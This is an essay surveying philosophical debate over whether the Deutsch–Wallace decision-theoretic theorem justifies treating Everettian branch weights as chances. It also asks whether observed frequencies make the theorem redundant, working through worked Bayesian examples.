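In statistics, chances should be close to long-run frequencies, though exceptions are possible. If an experimenter repeats the spin measurement 100 times, the branches on which the frequency of up differs from 1/3 by more than ten percentage points have a combined weight of about 3 per cent. After 1,000 measurements, it is less than one part in a billion. Weights are therefore related to frequencies as chances should be, but this helps only an experimenter who already lets weight guide her credence. The law of large numbers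 has the same limitation in a single world. Saunders grants that this pattern is necessary but not sufficient for treating weights as probabilities.

Chance is also associated with uncertainty. Saunders describes an observer who keeps her eyes closed during the measurement. Once the branches have formed, there are two observers, and neither knows which result she will see when she looks. He also gives an argument from behaviour that doesn't require ignorance. A householder who doesn't know when a flood will come can't devote everything to preparing for it, so she buys insurance. An agent who knows that a flood will occur on some branches and not on others is in the same practical position, because whatever she does beforehand affects all of them. These arguments allow for something like uncertainty, but they don't explain why the number should be 1/3.

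Saunders has a stronger argument about a problem called undermining. Lewis hoped to define chances by the best summary of everything that ever happens. On such a view, the chance of up today depends partly on future results. If it is 1/3, there is some small chance that every future result will be up. But if that happened, the best summary would be different, and today's chance wouldn't have been 1/3. Branch weights don't have this problem. The weight of up today depends on the present state, and it stays the same even on a branch of tiny weight where every later result is up.

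Bacciagaluppi and Ismael report another such argument from Everett, who justified the squared amplitude as the only measure of its kind that stays consistent over time. The fourth power of the amplitude's size, for example, initially gives the up branch a share of 1/5. If the down branch then splits into two equal parts, the up branch's share rises to 1/3, although that branch hasn't changed. With the squared amplitude, its share is 1/3 throughout.

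So one can define chance as the measure over branches that has these features, without mentioning credence. The theorem then proves something about chance that isn't true by definition, which answers the charge of circularity as it stands. But water in a river delta behaves in much the same way. Each channel's share depends only on what happens upstream, the shares add up to one, and further forks don't alter them. We would call a channel's share of the water a chance only if we were wondering where a floating cork would end up. Branch weights likewise count as chances mainly because they should guide expectations. Lewis thought that his principle captured all we know about chance. If he was right, nobody could characterise chance independently of the principle, and what Wallace hoped to do is impossible in any theory.

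Others have looked elsewhere for an independent definition of chance. Wilson (2013), in *Objective Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, argues that Wallace needs metaphysical principles as well as physics. He proposes that each complete branching history is a possible world. These worlds run exactly alike up to some time and then diverge, rather than splitting. An ordinary proposition, such as "the detector reads up", corresponds to the set of worlds in which it is true, and its chance is the combined weight of those worlds. The agent can then be uncertain in the usual way, since she doesn't know which world is hers. This gives chance a meaning independent of betting and adds nothing physical to the wavefunction. But Wilson accepts that the physics doesn't require his principles, and he recommends them because they are useful.

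In 2022, Isaac Wilhelm tried to base chances on frequencies by proposing that each branch has its own "centred" chances, given by the best summary of what happens along it. Franklin shows that this breaks the link between chance and credence. Suppose two experimenters have exactly the same history until tonight, and both have seen the result "up" in a third of their trials. From tomorrow, one continues to see up a third of the time, while the other sees it every time. On Wilhelm's account their chances already differ today, because they depend on the whole history of each branch, including its future. But the experimenters' brains are exactly alike today, so they have the same credences, which can't match both sets of chances, and neither experimenter can work out which set is hers.

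Franklin traces the mistake to confusing how often a result occurs along a branch with the range of futures an agent faces when she makes a choice. The two usually go together in a single world, but the range of futures should govern her credence. Wilhelm's chances therefore have the independence that Wallace wanted, but they don't satisfy the Principal Principle.

John Earman claimed in 2018 that the Principal Principle is a theorem of quantum mechanics even if there is only one world. He takes the quantum state to be an objective feature of a system, so the probabilities that follow from it are objective too. He then considers an agent who prepares the system in a known state and updates her credences by the standard quantum rule. Gleason's theorem then implies that her credences equal the objective probabilities, and Earman concludes that she needs no extra principle of rationality.

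Brown and Ben Porath answer that Earman has replaced Lewis's principle instead of deriving it, since an agent who could follow the principle wouldn't need Gleason's theorem. This seems partly a dispute about labels, because a proof that credences must equal chances would be valuable whatever it was called. Their other answers are stronger. Earman's version of quantum mechanics takes "measurement" and "objective probability" as basic terms, so it assumes the connection between the state and chance. His argument also has the same limits as Gleason's theorem, including the assumption of non-contextuality and the failure in two dimensions.

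### What each side can keep

A functionalist can stop claiming to have justified Lewis's principle in general and still keep an advantage over one-world theorists. If the axioms are acceptable, Everettians can prove that branch weights should guide credence, whatever we call the weights.

Wallace's wider conclusion is harder to accept. According to a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he suggests that objective chance may not even make sense outside Everettian quantum mechanics. If so, Abraham de Moivre, who wrote about games of chance in the eighteenth century, was unknowingly writing about quantum branching. The reviewer suspects that anyone whose definition of chance has this consequence is looking for the wrong sort of thing.

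Wallace (2026), in *The Case for the Everett Multiverse*, still identifies objective probabilities with branch weights, or at least takes them to depend on the weights. He writes that this "offers the possibility" of deriving Lewis's principle from much weaker assumptions than a one-world theory requires. This claim is more cautious than Saunders's, but Wallace doesn't discuss Brown and Ben Porath's objection.

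Deutsch doesn't need a reply, because he takes the theorem to be about rational choice and not about chances. As March notes, someone who doubts that chances exist can still use the theorem to make sense of probabilistic claims and to derive the Born rule. Little that is objective is lost on this view. For example, after 5,700 years, the branches on which a given carbon-14 nucleus has decayed have a combined weight of about one half, whether or not anyone has a credence about the decay. Saunders calls this a "disappearance theory of chance". He argues that physicists state quantum mechanics in the language of probability, so an account that abolishes probability is hardly an interpretation of quantum mechanics. But Deutsch keeps the language and explains it in terms of rational choice, which is a kind of interpretation.

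Bacciagaluppi and Ismael go further and doubt that rationality has to compel anyone to use the Born rule. They start from "general probabilities", which concern types of event, such as a spin of a fair roulette wheel. We arrive at these from stable frequencies, using a theory about which cases belong together. To get the chance of a particular result, we take into account everything we could normally know about the case.

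They imagine a gambler who will play roulette indefinitely, is certain that every number will come up, and must commit now to a single betting policy. They argue that if she has a good practical reason to treat the numbers on a fair wheel equally, an Everettian has the same reason to bet by branch weight. The argument is conditional, so it puts Everettians in the same position as everyone else. The theorem might still help to explain why the Born rule gives the right numbers, but Bacciagaluppi and Ismael think that Gleason's theorem or Everett's own argument could also do this.

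Brown and Ben Porath describe their view as very similar to Bacciagaluppi and Ismael's. They differ only in that Bacciagaluppi and Ismael go on to define chances that fit Lewis's principle, which Brown and Ben Porath consider unnecessary.

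## Is the theorem needed once agents have observed frequencies?

Max Born proposed his rule in 1926, long before anyone tried to derive it from decision theory, and physicists trust it because it keeps agreeing with experiment. In *Against Many Worlds*, Emily Adlam and Jacob Barandes point out that in some tests the agreement reaches 13 decimal places. An Everettian who knows this evidence might well bet by the Born rule without having heard of Deutsch or Wallace.

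But in a branching universe some observers see quite different results. Suppose up and down each have weight 1/2 and an experimenter measures the spin 100 times. Some of her successors will see up 80 times or more, on branches with a combined weight of less than one part in a billion. These are deviant branches, on which the recorded frequencies differ markedly from those the Born rule predicts.

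Dawid and Thébault (2014) argue in *Against the empirical viability of the Deutsch–Wallace–Everett approach to quantum mechanics* that the theorem helps nobody. They say it conflicts with learning from experience on a deviant branch and adds nothing on an ordinary one, where experience already gives agents reason to bet by the Born rule.

### What should someone on a deviant branch conclude?

Dawid and Thébault imagine a radioactive isotope that consistently decays at a different rate from the one the Born rule gives. Anyone with a little experience of betting would bet by the observed rate. But an agent who believes Everettian quantum mechanics and obeys the theorem's axioms would have to keep betting by the Born rule.

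In a one-world theory, physicists who kept getting such results would eventually reject the theory. Dawid and Thébault argue that an Everettian has nothing to reject, because the axioms of rationality were never based on data and the physics allows every sequence of results, since each occurs on some branch. One can deduce from the theory and the axioms which bets are rational, but not which results an agent will observe.

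They illustrate this with a version of Pascal's wager. A man believes that there is a one-in-a-million chance of an afterlife, where those who bet on it receive a million pounds and those who bet against it receive one pound. He should bet on the afterlife. But learning that there isn't one wouldn't show that his theory is false.

This comparison is weaker than it looks. The man gives the afterlife a probability of one in a million but bets on it because of the prize. The theorem separates the value of a prize from the weight of the branch that contains it, and his probability corresponds to the weight. A one-world theory with chances doesn't entail particular frequencies either, since it also allows every sequence of outcomes. To reject such a theory, physicists need a further rule about what to do when they see something very improbable.

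Deutsch (2015), in *The Logic of Experimental Tests, Particularly of Everettian Quantum Theory*, states the rule that physicists should see a scientific problem if the observed frequencies differ significantly from the numbers a theory calls probabilities, by a statistical test chosen independently of the results. He argues that one-world chance theories have to add this rule as an extra assumption, because a statement about probabilities implies nothing about what actually happens. He thinks Everettians don't have to add it, because of the Deutsch–Wallace theorem.

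His argument supposes that two gamblers accept versions of Everettian quantum mechanics with different laws of motion. The first gambler's version assigns the outcome "up" a weight of 0.5, and the second's assigns it 0.8. The first sells the second tickets for 65 each that pay 100 if the outcome is up. By the theorem, both should welcome the deal, since a ticket is worth 50 to the seller and 80 to the buyer. Over ten tickets, the buyer gains 150 if up occurs eight times, and the seller gains 150 if it occurs five times.

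When one gambler loses by a large enough margin, Deutsch holds that the result violates the loser's expectations. Both gamblers, and any scientist watching, should then provisionally count the loser's theory as refuted. For Deutsch, to expect a result under a theory is to hold that the theory would become problematic if the result did not occur, rather than to have a credence in the result. Observers on different branches will refute different theories, which Deutsch accepts because he thinks no scientific method can guarantee the truth.

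The argument depends on moving from "it was rational to bet on this result" to "this result was to be expected", a step Dawid and Thébault reject. Deutsch himself grants that a scientist's situation differs from a gambler's, because it is unclear what would count as winnings for discovering a true theory.

Brown and Ben Porath call his argument "subtle, if not convoluted" and suggest a simpler one. People who think all probabilities are credences still learn from experience, and they can regard it as part of scientific method to reconsider a theory when the observed frequencies differ too much from its predictions. Saunders and Wallace say that observers on deviant branches are merely unlucky. Brown and Ben Porath agree from the standpoint of the theorem, but if these observers follow Deutsch's rule, they must conclude that their theory is in trouble.

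### Why the objection spreads to ordinary branches

James Read defended the theorem in 2018 against the charge that it conflicts with learning from frequencies. He takes the theorem to apply only to agents who believe Everettian quantum mechanics. On his view, someone who sees deviant frequencies will stop believing the theory and can then bet by what she has observed, so observed statistics take priority over arguments from symmetry.

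But if statistics override the theorem on deviant branches, they should also override it on ordinary ones, where they favour the Born rule anyway. Read therefore largely accepts that the theorem is redundant. The main exception is an agent who believes Everettian quantum mechanics but has no statistical evidence for or against it. He adds that the theorem might strengthen the justification for the Principal Principle, but he doesn't think anyone needs it to show that betting by the Born rule is rational.

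Brown and Ben Porath doubt that the theorem justifies the principle, and remark that an agent so ignorant of the evidence would be very hard to find. In the Copenhagen interpretation, the traditional view that measurement collapses the state, physicists have only past statistics to support the Born rule. Everettians can use the same statistics and reason from them as physicists do when they estimate the half-life of carbon-14. Brown and Ben Porath therefore consider the charge of redundancy "a serious challenge" to those who endorse Deutsch and Wallace's arguments.

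### Obeying the theorem while doubting the theory

March denies that the theorem conflicts with learning from frequencies. Its axioms don't require the agent to believe Everettian quantum mechanics. The theorem fixes only her credences conditional on the theory and the state, so evidence can still lower her credence in the theory.

Suppose she divides her credence equally between Everettian quantum mechanics with a state that gives up a weight of 0.5, and a one-world rival that gives up a chance of 0.8. She then sees 8 ups in 10 trials. There are 45 possible orders for such a record, so under the rival its probability is

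45 × 0.8⁸ × 0.2² ≈ 0.302.

For Everettian quantum mechanics, the corresponding number is the total weight of the branches with exactly 8 ups, which is 45/1024, or about 0.044. Because she started with equal credences, Bayes' rule gives the rival a new credence of

0.302 / (0.302 + 0.044) ≈ 0.87.

Her credence in up on the next trial is now

0.87 × 0.8 + 0.13 × 0.5 ≈ 0.76.

Her credence in up is still 0.5, conditional on Everettian quantum mechanics being true and the state being what she thought. So she obeys the theorem while learning from the frequencies. If the pattern continues to 80 ups in 100 trials, her odds in favour of the rival will exceed 200 million to one.

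The isotope isn't a problem for her either. If she already gave some credence to a theory with the unusual decay rate, she will come to bet according to that rate. If she is certain of Everettian quantum mechanics but unsure of the state, she can conclude that the state isn't the one she thought most likely. Only someone who was certain of both from the start would have to ignore the record. As March points out, a Bayesian agent who is certain of any theory won't change her mind about it in response to evidence.

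Read's version has problems because it relies on belief rather than conditional credence. If believing a theory means having a credence of 1 in it, an agent who follows Bayes' rule can never stop believing it. If belief requires only a high credence, her credences can conflict. Suppose a credence of 0.8 is enough, and an agent has 0.9 in Everettian quantum mechanics and 0.1 in the rival. She believes the Everettian theory, so on Read's reading her credence in up must be 0.5. But averaging the two theories' probabilities for up, weighted by her credences, gives 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.53, and she can't have both credences.

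### What would make the frequencies evidence for many worlds?

The objection that the theorem is redundant assumes that it matters in practice only as a guide to betting. March replies that physicists also need to know which theories their results support, partly because this knowledge affects what they research. If they thought that Born-rule statistics supported only de Broglie–Bohm theory, a one-world theory in which the wavefunction guides particles with definite positions, they would put more effort into developing it.

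In the updating example, the agent needed a credence for her record conditional on Everettian quantum mechanics, and the theorem gave her 45/1024. Without it, she might reason that every sequence of results is certain to occur on some branch, and assign probability 1 to whichever sequence she saw. But then any ten results would favour Everettian quantum mechanics over the rival by at least nine to one, and a sequence with 8 ups would favour it by 149 to one. If she assigned no probability, no frequencies could count for or against the theory.

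With the weights, the evidence can raise or lower her credence in Everettian quantum mechanics. Five ups in ten trials would have raised it from 0.5 to about 0.90. This is what March means by saying that the theorem makes the Born rule a prediction of the theory.

Read relies on a different account of evidence in a branching universe, as do Brown and Ben Porath after him. In *Everett and evidence*, Greaves and Myrvold (2008) wanted to explain how statistics can support such a theory without first assuming that it is true. As March describes it, their agent treats branch weights like chances. If she supposes that up has a chance of p, or that it occurs on branches with weight p, she gives it a "quasi-credence" of p. If she treats the trials as exchangeable, she comes to think that the weight of up is close to the frequency she has observed.

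March objects that "branch weight" has two meanings, since Wallace uses it for the squared amplitude and Greaves and Myrvold use it for how much a rational agent should care about what happens on a branch. After seeing "up" in 100 of 300 trials, their agent concludes that she should assign "up" a weight of about 1/3. The squared amplitude may also be 1/3, but nothing in their account requires the two numbers to agree. The theory therefore didn't predict the frequency and gains no support from it. An Everettian needs the theorem, or something equivalent, to connect the two numbers.

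Dawid and Thébault also see this gap. They accept that evidence could refute Greaves and Myrvold's version of the theory, but they call it an "empty shell", because one could adjust the weights to fit any statistics without changing the rest of it. They compare it to a theory of gases that omits Newton's force law and takes the distribution of molecular speeds from measurements.

March also worries about relying on frequencies alone, because they concern only the kinds of experiment people have performed, while the Born rule covers every possible experiment, including those nobody will ever do. March grants that one could generalise to all experiments from the agreement between weights and frequencies in past ones.

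I think this is a good answer to Brown and Ben Porath. A physicist doesn't need the theorem to choose her bets, but her success in betting doesn't by itself make the results evidence for many worlds. March acknowledges one large exception, which is that Everettians who add the Born rule to their theory as a postulate get the prediction without the theorem.

### Three blocked routes

In *Against Many Worlds* (July 2026), Adlam and Barandes argue that Everettians can't add the Born rule in this way. They claim that such a rule can only be postulated, deduced or inferred by induction, and that the many-worlds interpretation rules out all three.

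They refuse to postulate probabilities because the theory's basic laws describe only the wavefunction and its evolution. Branches, detectors and observers emerge from these, so the basic laws mention nothing that could have a probability. Similarly, if we derived tables and chairs from chemistry, we couldn't then add an axiom that they are all yellow. Everettians could make branches fundamental, but they would then be adding structure to quantum mechanics, as their one-world rivals do.

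Adlam and Barandes argue that nobody can deduce probabilities from premises that contain none. Adding symmetry to the premises doesn't help. We can infer where a dart is likely to land from the dartboard's rotational symmetry only if the throws have the same symmetry, and the many-worlds theory has nothing that corresponds to a throw. Adding axioms of rationality doesn't help either. If an agent asks why she should be rational in Wallace's sense, the natural answer is that she is then more likely to succeed, which already assumes a notion of probability. Besides, some of her successors will prosper despite breaking the axioms.

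Even in a single world, gamblers who ignore the chances sometimes do well, and Papineau argued that nobody has explained why they should choose by the chances there either. Wallace also defends his axioms mainly as conditions on coherent preference and feasible action, not as rules for succeeding. A sceptic can still reject the axioms, but this part of the objection also applies if there is only one world.

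The argument against induction bears most directly on Brown and Ben Porath. In a single world, we can assume that the regularities we have seen will continue, and we may be right. But in many worlds, every possible future follows every possible past, so observers can't all see their past regularities continue. Adlam and Barandes conclude that what an observer has seen is irrelevant to what she will see next. They also don't think she can infer the Born rule as the best explanation of her results, because a bare stipulation explains nothing.

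If they are right, an Everettian physicist with a century of results has no more reason than a novice to use the Born rule tomorrow. Past statistics could not replace the theorem, but the theorem would also fail.

### Postulating chances for future records

Baxter (2026), in *Does Probability Require a Single History?*, defends the option of postulating the Born rule. Before a measurement, it is certain that both an up record and a down record will exist. But each later observer has only one of them as her own, and Baxter's chances concern which one. If a dealer shuffles four aces and gives one to each of four players, someone is certain to get the ace of spades, yet each player has a one-in-four chance of getting it. Baxter admits that the players are distinct before the deal, whereas the later observers all continue the same person, but argues that the postulate doesn't require the observers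 to be distinct before the measurement.

Baxter replies to the objection about yellow chairs that a chair's colour is a physical feature, which the underlying physics constrains. The quantum state already fixes the weights of the emergent records, and the Born postulate only interprets those weights as chances, without changing any physical facts. Selecting a single outcome doesn't explain the values of the chances either. A collapse could follow any probabilities, so collapse theories also have to postulate the Born rule.

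Adlam and Barandes also say that the vast majority of branches lack the regularities of the Born rule. Baxter points out that this is true only if every sequence of results counts equally. If one result has weight 0.9 in each of 100 measurements, fewer than one in a trillion of the possible sequences contain that result between 85 and 95 times, but those sequences carry about 94 per cent of the total weight.

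The claim that past results are irrelevant is also too strong. They are irrelevant to an observer who already knows the weights, just as a record of tosses is irrelevant to someone who knows a coin's chance of heads. But an observer who is unsure of the law or the state can learn about them from her results and change her predictions, as the agent who saw 8 ups did. This reply works only if weights can guide her credences. Baxter relies on the postulate for this, and Wallace relies on the theorem.

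If Baxter is right, past statistics are good evidence and Everettians can do without the theorem, as Brown and Ben Porath suspected. But Everettians would then have to accept an additional law of objective chance, which Brown and Ben Porath hoped to avoid, and would still need the Principal Principle to connect those chances with credences. Baxter doesn't think the theorem could supply the chances by itself, because proving that rational agents must use the weights doesn't establish that the weights are objective probabilities.

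Brown and Ben Porath could instead rely on de Finetti, whose agent needs no chances and only has to regard the order of the results as irrelevant. But someone who knows that every sequence will occur needs a reason to regard it that way, and the theorem provides one. When she repeats a measurement on identically prepared particles, the weight of a sequence depends on how many ups it contains and not on their order. If her credences follow the weights and she is unsure of the state, she will treat the trials as exchangeable and learn from frequencies as de Finetti described. So an Everettian who rejects Baxter's postulate may need the theorem, or something like it, to justify relying on past statistics.
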